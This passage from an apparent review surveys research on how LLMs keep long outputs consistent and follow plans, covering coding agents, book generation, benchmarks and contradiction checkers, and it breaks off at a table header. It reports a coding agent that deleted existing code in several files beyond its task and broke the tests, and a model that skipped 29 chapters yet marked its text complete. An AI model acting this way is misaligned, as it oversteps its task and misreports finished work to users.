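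Written rules worked better than examples. Zhu and colleagues made all the existing files use one option and then asked agents for the other. The agents produced working code with the requested option in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule explicitly took priority over the existing code, in 38 of 60 when they had only a code example of that option, and in none when they had no guidance.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what happens when the written rule is out of date. Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents which conventions to use, and developers often forget to update it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used a logging tool. For each of the 16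 kinds of choice, they also included the reverse conflict, so an agent's general preference for one option could not explain the result.

Two agents added a feature to each project twice, once with an extra sentence in the user's instructions and once without it, for 320 runs in total. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report any disagreement.

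| Result | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the instruction file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs in which the agent reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the existing code after the extra sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

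Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the existing code. Claude Code nearly always detected the conflict but usually wrote the inconsistent code anyway. In 20 runs, Codex restored consistency by changing the existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code and all the tests passed.

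Xu and Wu attribute the result to training. An agent receives the instruction file as an instruction, but it sees the code only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that agents follow an explicit rule more readily than a pattern they have to infer. Placing the same rule in a code comment would help separate the two explanations, because the agent would then receive both the rule and the code as tool output.

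Neither explanation applies directly when a model writes nine files in a single pass. If a comment in the first file says that all field names have underscores, the model wrote that comment as well as every later use of `user_id`. In the coin-flip experiments described earlier, actual flips influenced models more than a stated bias did, whereas the coding agents followed a stated rule over consistent examples. The agents' rule came from outside, and they had been trained to follow instructions, while some of the coin-flip models had not. A rule in the user's request should therefore keep the model using `user_id` in the ninth file more reliably than a comment it wrote itself.

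## Whether long outputs follow their own plans

A comment that sets a rule for field names is a small plan. Before beginning a long text, models often write much larger plans, such as a list of files or an outline of every chapter. Plan adherence is how closely the text follows the plan. Researchers can measure it by comparing each part of the text with the part of the plan that describes it.

### A book and its chapter plans

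In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to plan and write a whole book in one generation. They used other language models to summarise the scenes and chapters of about 6,000 public-domain books, then trained their own model in the opposite direction, from a request to a plan and from the plan to the original text. The plans take up 43% of the tokens in the median training example.

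The model first writes a short preview of the book, then a book plan that covers things like the characters, main storylines and rules of the world. Next it plans and writes chapter 1. For each later chapter, it writes a chapter plan, a list of scenes and then the text.

Zierstek and colleagues gave the model 360 requests and scored, on a scale from 1 to 7, how closely each chapter followed its own plan. They report the scores as percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. The average was 73.1% for chapter 1, 65.4% for chapter 2 and 50.8% for the last chapter they evaluated. The decline was uneven, and one chapter between chapter 2 and the last averaged only 37.2%. A score of 50.8% is about 4 on the original scale, so it doesn't mean that half of the planned events were missing.

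Chapter 1 is a poor starting point for the comparison because the model plans it directly from the book plan, before writing any prose, whereas it plans the other chapters after finishing chapter 1. Zierstek and colleagues say this difference partly explains the drop between the first two chapters. From chapter 2 onward, the score falls by about 15 points, compared with 22 when chapter 1 is included.

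From chapter 2 on, each plan comes shortly before its chapter, so the distance between plan and text doesn't grow as the book goes on. But the amount of other text in the context does grow, which could dilute the model's attention to the plan. Some of that text is plans for other chapters, which may interfere with the current one, much as a second code for the river interfered with retrieving the right one in the test described earlier.

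Some of the decline may be unrelated to the plan. This model's very long generations eventually become repetitive and never recover, and a chapter of repeated sentences would score badly regardless of the plan. The averages for late chapters include only books with many chapters, so they may also reflect a different mix of requests.

Content was already going missing before the model wrote any prose, as the scores for the earlier steps show.

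| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| From request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| From preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| From book plan to first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The low scores in the second row are more likely due to a mismatch with the training data than to the length of the context, since the book plan follows soon after the preview. The model learned to plan from old books, but most of the requests were for modern kinds of story. The third row is harder to interpret, because a first chapter should contain only a small part of what a book plan describes.

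### Attention to a plan that the text does not follow

Zierstek and colleagues measured attention in 128 generated books to find out whether the model still used its plans. While the model wrote a chapter, roughly half of its attention went to that chapter and the rest to earlier context. In one book, attention to the rules of the world rose when the text turned to political factions and their alliances. The model still attended strongly to the plan in late chapters, even though it could also attend to the finished chapters. The researchers conclude that the model was still using the plan.

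The falling scores show that this attention was not enough to make the text follow the plan. The measurement may also overstate how much the model used the plan, because the earlier parts of the context include the first token, which can act as an attention sink. For late chapters, they also include all the finished prose. A more direct test would swap one chapter's plan for a plan from another book and measure how much the chapter changes.

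### Skipped sections and early endings

A text can also leave out parts it was supposed to contain. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) present *VOLTBench*, a benchmark of requests for stories, diaries, building designs and code libraries with 5 to 500 sections. They ran each request five times. The user set the number of sections, so leaving some out breaks an instruction as well as the structure of the text. The models failed in about half of the cases with up to 50 sections, and every model failed with more than 50.

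On a task with 100 sections and a target of 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, and LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long outputs, wrote 6,320. He et al. measure length volatility as the standard deviation of a model's five output lengths divided by their mean, which was 45% for LongWriter-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's volatility was only 1.9% because it stopped after two sections every time, so a low value isn't necessarily good. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

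In most failures, the model either stopped early or skipped ahead. He and colleagues report one example in which a model had to write a diary for 40 days but produced a fantasy story instead. It wrote chapters 1 to 10, jumped to chapter 40, and printed the marker that the prompt required at the end of a complete text. The story opens with a title line that appears in the benchmark's story prompt but not in its diary prompt, so the researchers may have paired the output with the wrong prompt, though skipping 29 chapters is an error under either one.

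In chapter 10 the heroine founds a museum "years later", and in chapter 40 she sits in it near the end of her life. A reader who followed the events but not the chapter numbers might miss the gap and think the story was complete.

He and colleagues also tracked attention to the prompt words that stated the requirements. In Qwen2.5-7B, this attention peaked at the start of each new section. An unusually high peak came around token 750, just before the model jumped to the final section. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive.

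The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. The high peak could be part of the jump rather than its cause, because a model about to write "Chapter 40" has to get the number 40 from the prompt.

They then changed how the software chose tokens. It blocked the end-of-output token until the last section had begun, and it made the next heading much more likely once a section had reached its target length. With these changes, the average output of Qwen2.5-7B on the 100-section task rose from 445 words to 15,651. The model could evidently keep writing if something moved it on to the next section. But the software enforced the structure, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at following it.

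### LongGenBench and instructions tied to positions

Omissions of this kind were already familiar in 2024, when Wu, Hee and colleagues tested ten models in *LongGenbench*. They asked for outputs of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a design for a 100-storey building. Each prompt also contained instructions for particular places in the output. The building, for example, might need a gym on the 34th floor, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th up.

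GPT-4o mini wrote 97% of the required sections in the shorter version but followed only 28% of the instructions tied to positions, and no other model did noticeably better. Compliance declined after about 4,000 tokens of output. Instructions that applied at regular intervals were the hardest to follow, perhaps because the model had to work out where they applied.

Wu and colleagues also calculated compliance using only the sections that a model had written. By that measure, all eight models tested at both lengths did better in the 32,000-token version than in the shorter one. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 24.9% to 35.8%, while the share of sections it completed fell from 79.3% to 63.1%. Much of the harm from length therefore came from missing sections. The missing sections were probably mostly late ones, where compliance was worst, so leaving them out would raise the score.

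The models are now old, but a study by He and colleagues found a similar weakness in somewhat newer ones. When the researchers asked for 500 sections and placed special requirements on 100 of them, no model met the requirements in more than 40 of those 100.

### How much of the coming text a model has prepared

A written plan would matter less if the model's hidden states, or activations, also encoded the coming text. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the next paragraph they could recover from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line before it.

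They used two methods. In the copying method, they put the activations into a fresh copy of the model, with no other context, and let it write. In the mapping method, they trained a linear formula to turn the activations into a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and decoded that summary into words. They compared each result with the paragraph the model had written, using a measure on which texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

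| Information available | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, copying method | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, mapping method | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

The activations were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. They revealed the subject much better than the details. With the mapping method, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared a moderate amount of detail with the real one. With the copying method, 15% did.

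Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole output from the model's activations at the end of the request. The outline matched the output's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but matched its details at least minimally in only 24%. The request already names the subject, so a matching subject is weak evidence that the model had planned anything.

In another experiment, Gemma 2 9B wrote two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. The researchers applied the copying method near the paragraph break and measured how similar the recovered text was to the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

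These models seem to prepare a topic mainly when they reach it. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that attention peaks at the start of each section, where a model may be looking up what comes next. If so, the model relies largely on a written outline to plan, and the text can depart from that outline whenever the lookup fails at the start of a section.

However, Pochinkov and colleagues studied only two small models, and a plan could be spread over many positions or stored in a form that these methods can't read. They also cite earlier research that found signs of planning in poems.

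### Plan compliance in coding agents

Coding agents provide far more data on plans, though under different conditions. The plan usually comes from the agent's developers, and the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts to fix real bugs with SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. The attempts covered four models and eight versions of the instructions.

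The standard plan has four phases. The agent should find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change with tests. Liu and colleagues score an attempt on three measures:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order compliance** is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
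- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that were planned or occurred. It falls below 1 when the agent does something outside the plan.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent writes a test at step 1, first looks for the relevant code at step 5, changes the code at step 8 and checks the change at step 10. All four planned phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. In the planned order, their first occurrences are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these numbers form a rising series (1, 8 and 10, for example), so order compliance is 3/4. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 1. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

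An agent that only finds the code and changes it scores 0.5 for both phase compliance and order compliance, which gives about 0.63 overall. The missing phases lower both scores. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests has a phase fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of about 0.93. Running those tests is good practice, but it lowers the overall score almost as much as doing the phases in the wrong order.

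In two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. With GPT-5 mini, failed attempts tended to follow the plan more closely, though this could be chance. It often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy and kept closer to the plan when it was hard, so bug difficulty affected both compliance and success.

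Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect. All four models fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. Removing just one phase of the plan generally did more harm than removing all of it, perhaps because the models then followed an incomplete procedure instead of falling back on the one they had learned in training. The comparison is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, which often stopped producing valid commands when the plan changed.

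### Reminders every five steps

In another version, Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan into the context after every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs. Compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 but stayed about the same for the other three, so the reminders must have helped those models in a way that the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated parts of a project. They did not test whether a different message every five steps would have helped as much, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the plan itself.

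Nobody can insert a reminder partway through a single-pass output, but the model can write one itself. The chapter plans in the book-writing study work somewhat like such reminders, but the chapters still moved further from the plans as the book went on.

### Plans that agents declare themselves

Agents can also write their own plans, which makes them more like a model that outlines a text before writing it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time with the plan in their context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

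Between 12% and 45% of runs passed on three of the four benchmarks. (The paper's summary gives 22–45%, but its table includes a value of 12.1%.) On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the same table shows pass rates of 42–68%, although the text gives a narrower range.

Runs with longer plans passed less often. This would happen even if the risk of failure were the same at every step, because a run passes only if every step does, as with the uses of a name in the earlier calculation. The table gives the average pass rate for the three models and, in brackets, the rate expected at a constant risk per step, calculated from the plans with four or five steps.

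| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 41% | 12% (28%) | 0.4% (17%) |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 32% | 21% (19%) | 10% (10%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 20% | 11% (10%) | 11% (4%) |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 65% | 53% (53%) | 39% (42%) |

On the two website benchmarks, the decline is almost exactly what a constant risk at each step would produce. On SWE-bench Verified, the longest plans did better than expected, though that figure varied a lot between runs. The decline is much steeper only on ALFWorld, where the limit on the number of actions may have cut off some of the longer plans. The results are weak evidence that agents lose track of their plans as they go, but they show that a modest risk at each step is enough to break most ten-step plans.

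The percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's results agreed with two human readers' judgments only a little better than chance (0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two readers agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), so it is often debatable whether an agent has followed its plan.

Simply having a plan in the context made little difference to success. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate rose from 44% to 48% on ALFWorld and fell from 38% to 36% on SWE-bench Verified. The same model did better on ALFWorld when software made it follow the plan step by step. It succeeded in 56% of tasks with a fixed plan, and in 63% when it could revise the remaining steps after each result.

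### When leaving a plan is the right decision

Perfect adherence to a plan is a poor goal because plans sometimes have to change. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent may plan to take a cup from a cupboard and find the cupboard empty. All three models did better there with a plan they could revise than with a fixed one. On SWE-bench Verified, however, two of the three did better with the fixed plan.

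For each model, Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 bugs that the agent fixed consistently without a plan but never with the standard plan. In the cases they examined, the plan led the agent to write a faulty test for the bug, and the agent then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and found the right fix. They warn that a model may have remembered some of these fixes from its training data. They advise monitoring compliance with the plan for signs of trouble, but not training agents to maximise it.

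A model writing in a single pass gets no error messages or search results, so it has fewer reasons to change its plan. But its own text can make the plan unworkable. Suppose an outline calls for a teacher to come to the rescue in chapter 9, but the model has the teacher die in chapter 6. Following the outline would make the story contradict itself, while giving the rescue to another character would keep the story consistent but lower the chapter's score for plan adherence.

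The harm from changing a plan depends on what already relies on it. In the earlier example of tests planned for the fifth file, the first file might contain a script that runs the tests from there. A model writing in a single pass can't go back to correct that script, so it would do better to keep to the plan, even if another layout would have been neater.

A good departure from a plan therefore has a reason, leaves intact whatever depends on the old plan, and is clear to a reader who needs to know about it. The jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40 met none of these conditions. Nothing in the story required it, the user had asked for every chapter, and the model marked the text as complete at the end.

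## How inconsistencies are detected

The checks that need the least computation apply fixed rules to names, fields and other items that software can extract reliably. For example, a short program can find a jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40 by reading only the chapter numbers. Checks that need more computation have an LLM judge read the whole text to find errors that require following the story, such as a teacher who dies in chapter 6 and comes to the rescue in chapter 9. A third kind uses the probabilities that the model computed while generating the text.

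### Comparing uses with definitions

Mothukuri and Parizi checked generated code with fixed rules to find the structural failures described earlier. Their checker first maps the whole project, including the files the model has just written, and then goes through the calls from one file to another. For each call, it compares the fields that one side supplies with the fields that the other side reads, and reports any that are read but not supplied.

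If the checker can link the first and ninth files of the running example, it will find `user_id` in one list and `userId` in the other. The frequency of each spelling doesn't matter, since a single definition is enough to reveal 400 wrong uses. Another rule covers missing settings. The checker collects every place where the code reads a setting, drops those where the code can handle a missing value, and compares the rest with the project's configuration files. Each report includes the broken rule, the files and lines involved, and the condition the code must meet.

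The checker takes a median of 47 milliseconds per file. Building the maps accounts for 99.8% of that, so applying all the rules takes about a tenth of a millisecond. Files in large projects take longer. A project with 435 files and 70,000 lines took 233 seconds, or about half a second per file.

Mothukuri and Parizi designed the rules to report only faults that the checker can prove. They measured how many of the reports were right, but not how many faults the checker missed. The checker maps calls separately for Python and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with declared types), so it may have no link to follow between a web page and the Python server it requests data from. It also compares only names, so if one file stores a distance in miles and another reads the same field as kilometres, it finds nothing wrong.

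### The majority rule

Some conventions have no written definition to check against. For example, a project may require a login for every request that changes a user's account but never state this rule. Mothukuri and Parizi infer such rules from what most of the code does. They apply this method to routes, the addresses at which a web server answers particular kinds of request, and to guards, the checks that run before the server answers.

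The checker groups routes by the part of the address that names the resource, such as `users`, and ignores groups that are normally public, such as documentation. In each group of at least four routes, it finds the most common guard. If at least 90% of the routes have this guard, it flags any route that can create, change or delete data but lacks the guard.

These two thresholds are poorly matched. One unguarded route in a group of nine lowers the share of guarded routes to 89%, so the rule can't flag anything in groups of fewer than ten.

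The rule found nothing in the 336 test outputs or the 43 public projects. Mothukuri and Parizi explain that most of the public projects apply the login check once for the whole application instead of route by route, which leaves no exceptions to find. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate the rule would be in a project that has such exceptions.

The same idea works for names. Suppose a program contains 48 uses of `user_id` and 3 of `userId`. If the checker ignores underscores and capitalization, both become `userid`, so it counts them as variants of one name. `user_id` has a 94% share, which is above the threshold, so the checker flags the three uses of `userId`. This takes a single pass through the text and very little computation. The flagged uses still need checking, because they may belong to a function that correctly converts one spelling into the other.

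A majority rule can also miss the programs with the most drift. In the counting model described earlier, nearly 40% of programs with a slip at the 11th of 500 uses would end up with `userId` in more than 10% of uses, and the rule would flag none of that 40%. A lower threshold would catch more of these, but it would also flag programs that deliberately use one spelling in Python and the other in JavaScript.

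### What an LLM judge does

If a story gives a character's age as 34 in one chapter and 36 in another, neither number has a majority. The second age may not appear as a number at all, for example if the character is "two years older" than someone else. LLM judges can handle such cases because they take meaning into account. ConStory-Checker, the judge from Li and colleagues, extracts suspicious passages for each of five error categories and compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it reports both quotations with their positions, an explanation and the type of error, in a fixed format that other software can read.

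In one report, the judge pairs a sentence about Dorian's blue eyes with a later one in which he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". An editor can confirm this error from the two quotations without rereading the story.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Checking every pair among *n* statements takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. A story with 200 statements requires 19,900 comparisons, and one with 2,000 requires almost two million, about a hundred times as many. The number of false alarms grows with the number of comparisons. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs would produce about 199 false alarms in the shorter story.

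Ahuja and colleagues tried this approach on their collection of tales, half of which contained a planted error. They ran a small model trained to recognise contradictory sentences on every pair of sentences in both orders, which makes 1,560 comparisons for a 40-sentence tale. The model was 91% accurate on a standard test of sentence pairs but only 53% accurate on whole tales, barely better than guessing.

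Another measure is whether a checker gives the right verdict and, for a faulty story, points to the right sentences. A checker that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on this measure, while the pairwise model scored 0.04. Sentences that are consistent within a story often look contradictory when a checker reads them without the rest of the text. For example, a door can be locked on one page and open on the next because someone unlocked it in between.

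Screening sentence pairs with a small model first leaves fewer for a larger model to examine. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a framework for finding contradictions in legal documents, a small model reads a filtered set of sentence pairs. A large language model then examines the pairs that the small model labels as contradictory or judges with a confidence of 0.7 or less, and human annotators check the results. The framework misses any contradiction that the small model labels as not contradictory with a confidence above 0.7.

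Another way is to compare only statements about the same subject. If the 200 statements are spread evenly over 20 subjects, 900 pairs remain instead of 19,900. But this method would never compare a rule filed under "magic" with a scene filed under the magician's name.

ConStory-Checker appears to avoid most of this computation. In their published prompts, Li and colleagues ask the judge for finished pairs of contradictory passages, so the judge seems to compare passages within a single response for each category. A 10,000-word story is about 12,500 to 16,700 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, so five readings take about 63,000 to 83,000 tokens. The drawback is that nobody can tell which pairs the judge has compared.

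Long texts make checking more expensive. Wan and Chen's method checks the last 10,000 words of a story, so a whole 100,000-word novel would take ten such windows, and the judge would read each one along with all the text before it. For all five categories, the judge would read 2.75 million words, or 3.4 to 4.6 million tokens. This input would cost about $0.75 to $1 at the $0.22 per million tokens that Wan and Chen give for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the judge's answers would add to that. Their own judge was a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they used only half as many stories at 100,000 words because judging them was expensive.

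### A test with 1,000 planted errors

To measure ConStory-Checker's accuracy, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for errors. ConStory-Checker made 622 reports, of which 550 matched a planted error. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.884, and its recall, the share of planted errors it found, was 0.550. The table gives the results by category.

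| Category | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Novelists' average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Factual detail | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Narrative style | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| Timeline and plot | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World-building | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.139 |

The judge missed almost two-thirds of the errors in narrative style, which include shifts of perspective and tone. This may be because a change of style is often spread over many sentences, while the judge has to quote two passages that conflict. Its counts therefore understate style errors more than factual errors. But recall differs by less than a factor of two, so it can't explain why the judge reported about 50 times as many factual errors as style errors in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories.

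The novelists' results are less clear. The paper's text gives their recall as 17.1%, but its table gives 13.9%. The table averages the two novelists, so the higher figure may belong to the better one, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the comparison is unfair to human readers. The novelists received $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, which leaves about seven minutes per story if they worked 12 hours a day. An editor with more time would probably find more inconsistencies.

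The judge's precision may be higher than 0.884, because a real mistake that the Qwen model made by accident counted as a false alarm. But every story in the test had planted errors, so the judge's false alarm rate on clean stories is unknown.

Recall may be lower on natural errors than on planted ones. A model asked to write a contradiction will tend to state both halves plainly, and it will choose errors that fit the categories it was given. A natural contradiction may depend on an inference, such as working out a character's age from two dates many chapters apart.

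Planted text can also stand out from its surroundings. Wan and Chen's judge flagged some kind of error in 79% of the harmless control pairs, most often a shift of style that the insertion caused.

### Accuracy on other documents

False alarms matter most when contradictions are rare. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent documents. The documents averaged about 38 sentences, far shorter than the stories above. The paper compared three methods, which were asking a single question, taking a majority vote over several answers, and making a second call in which the model reviewed its first answer. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results, assuming that only one document in ten is inconsistent.

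| Method | Precision | Recall | Consistent documents flagged | Precision if 10% are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 64% | 76% | 40% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| Review of the first answer | 82% | 67% | 14% | 34% |

With a single question, more than four out of five flags in such a collection would be false alarms. Adding a review call considerably reduces the false alarms but misses more real contradictions. With Llama 3.2 90B, a weaker model, reviewing the first answer reduced recall from 62% to 27%.

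A model can correctly flag a document as inconsistent but fail to quote the inconsistent sentence, as GPT-4o did in 30% of the documents it correctly flagged when asked a single question. Tan and colleagues therefore removed the sentences the model had quoted and had it search again, repeating this until it found nothing more. They used a final call to narrow down the list of quoted sentences. This method took about three repeats per document on average and raised the share of inconsistent documents in which the model quoted the right sentence from 54% to 57%. It did not change which documents the model flagged, because that depended only on its first answer.

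Other tests of models from 2025 or earlier gave worse results. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models that check documents before another model uses them to answer a question. Their accuracy on contradictions within a single document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and the prompt.

In the study by Ahuja and colleagues, the best model correctly judged 76% of stories averaging 731 words, but only 61% of stories averaging 2,703 words. More reasoning before the answer usually improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it. The researchers observed that reasoning models often kept examining a wrong hypothesis until they accepted it.

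Models and people also made different mistakes. Models took a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost count of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported an error where a character says he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tries on several suits. English students seldom made such mistakes but overlooked more details, so they had higher precision than the best models but lower recall. Models are therefore better at searching the full text, and people are well suited to checking what the models flag.

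These accuracy figures come from tests with different documents, models and ways of planting errors, so they can't be ranked against each other. But Wan and Chen's judge found 119 of 120 planted contradictions, so explicit ones now seem easy for a strong judge to find, even in a novel. How well such a judge finds subtle contradictions is still largely unmeasured.

### The writing model's own uncertainty

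The writing model computes a probability for every possible next token anyway, so a measure of its uncertainty is almost free if the software records it during generation. Li and colleagues used entropy, which for probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 97% and 3% give about 0.19 bits. For two open Qwen models, Li and colleagues averaged the entropy over all tokens in the passages that contained errors and compared it with the average for the whole text. The paper's appendix adds two related measures.

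| Measure | Qwen3-30B: whole text | Qwen3-30B: errors | Qwen3-4B: whole text | Qwen3-4B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.14 | 1.28 (+12%) | 1.07 | 1.28 (+19%) |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.690 | 0.652 (−5%) | 0.710 | 0.653 (−8%) |
| Perplexity | 1.89 | 1.94 (+3%) | 1.86 | 1.96 (+6%) |

All three measures indicate greater uncertainty in the passages with errors, but they are not independent evidence because they all come from the same probabilities.

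Li and colleagues call entropy an early-warning signal and suggest that software start a check whenever entropy passes a threshold. But they did not test any threshold, and the averages alone can't show whether one would work, because that depends on how much entropy varies from passage to passage. They do not report that variation.

Suppose that one passage in 200 contains a contradiction, that entropy follows a bell curve among both correct and contradictory passages, and that the alarm goes off above 1.28 bits. For the larger Qwen model, this would catch half of the contradictions. Even with the same difference between the two groups' averages, the rate of false alarms depends on the standard deviation within each group. If it is 0.05 bits, only 0.3% of correct passages trigger the alarm and nearly half of all alarms are right. If it is 0.4 bits, 37% of correct passages trigger the alarm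 and fewer than 1% of alarms are right.

The comparison with the whole text is also weak because many contradictions involve names, ages and dates, which a model may be uncertain about even when it makes no mistake. When a story first mentions a character's age, for example, many numbers would do equally well. A fairer test would compare wrong ages with correct ones. Li and colleagues could also measure entropy only for the errors their judge found, and the errors it missed may have had a different entropy.

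An entropy alarm would miss some slips. If `userId` has a probability of 2% and `user_id` has the other 98%, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, far below the average for a story. If the model then chooses `userId`, that token's low probability would be a better warning. But neither measure helps once the model favors the wrong spelling. If it gives `userId` a probability of 97%, the entropy is as low as when it gives `user_id` the same probability, and the chosen token has a high probability too.

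An entropy alarm also marks only one passage, not the earlier one it may contradict, so a judge or a person still has to search for the conflict. With the wider spread in the example above, they would have to check more than a third of all passages and would still miss half of the contradictions.

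## Ways to keep a long output consistent

A rule that a text states once can lose influence as the text grows, so the simplest remedy is to repeat it. In the experiments described earlier, reminders corrected a corrupted counter within two steps and helped coding agents fix more bugs. A model writing in a single pass can remind itself, for example by opening each of the nine files with a 50-token comment listing the fields of the user record. If attention were uniform, nine copies would receive 2.25% of it in a 20,000-token context, compared with 0.25% for one copy. The eight extra copies would add only 400 tokens, but if any of them contained a mistake, the model might follow it instead of the correct version.

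### A written record in place of the earlier text

NSTAgent, a system by Wan and Chen, writes a novel one chapter at a time. The prompt for each chapter contains the user's request, a fixed outline, and a record of the characters, past events and unkept promises, but not the earlier chapters. The record has one description of each character, covering details such as location, knowledge and possessions, which the model overwrites when something changes. A promise, such as an unanswered question, stays in the record until a chapter fulfils it. The model can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct specific passages in them. Even when the novel reaches 100,000 words, the record holds only about a dozen characters and fewer than ten open promises.

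Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with the running summary described earlier, which the model rewrites after every chapter and can lose details or change numbers each time. At 100,000 words, the judge counted 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words for NSTAgent with both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. For the summary, it counted 11.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures include abandoned plot elements, which the earlier table left out. The two methods cost about the same, at $1.32 and $1.39 per novel with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

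Wan and Chen attribute the benefit mainly to the record, but the other tools helped at least as much in their test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words. The full system had 8.4 reports per 10,000 words. Removing the record raised this to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting raised it to 9.8. A record can't hold every detail, so access to the exact earlier wording still matters.

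### ConWriter's memory, checks and repairs

ConWriter checks each scene of a story before later scenes can build on it. Its static memory holds what should never change, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the style. Its dynamic memory holds the events so far, the current state of characters and objects, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

For each scene, the system retrieves the relevant entries and lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what it must not change. Suppose the magician loses a memory with each use of magic and will light a fire by magic in the next scene. The lists might specify that the magician must lose a memory and must not recall anything lost earlier. The model then drafts the scene with these lists in its prompt.

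A validation step checks for violations of the lists and for other errors, such as in the timeline or style. A separate monitor estimates uncertainty from the token probabilities, or from vocabulary and punctuation if the model doesn't supply probabilities. A scene with high uncertainty gets more checking, but uncertainty alone can't trigger a repair. If validation finds a violation, the model rewrites only the sentences involved, and the system checks the scene again. After a limited number of failures, the system rejects the scene. Only accepted scenes enter the dynamic memory and the finished story, so a rejection could leave a gap in the plot.

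*ConWriter* reports a test on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with three base models. The table gives the average number of errors per 10,000 words across the models, with o4-mini as the judge.

| Minimum length in words | Direct generation | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
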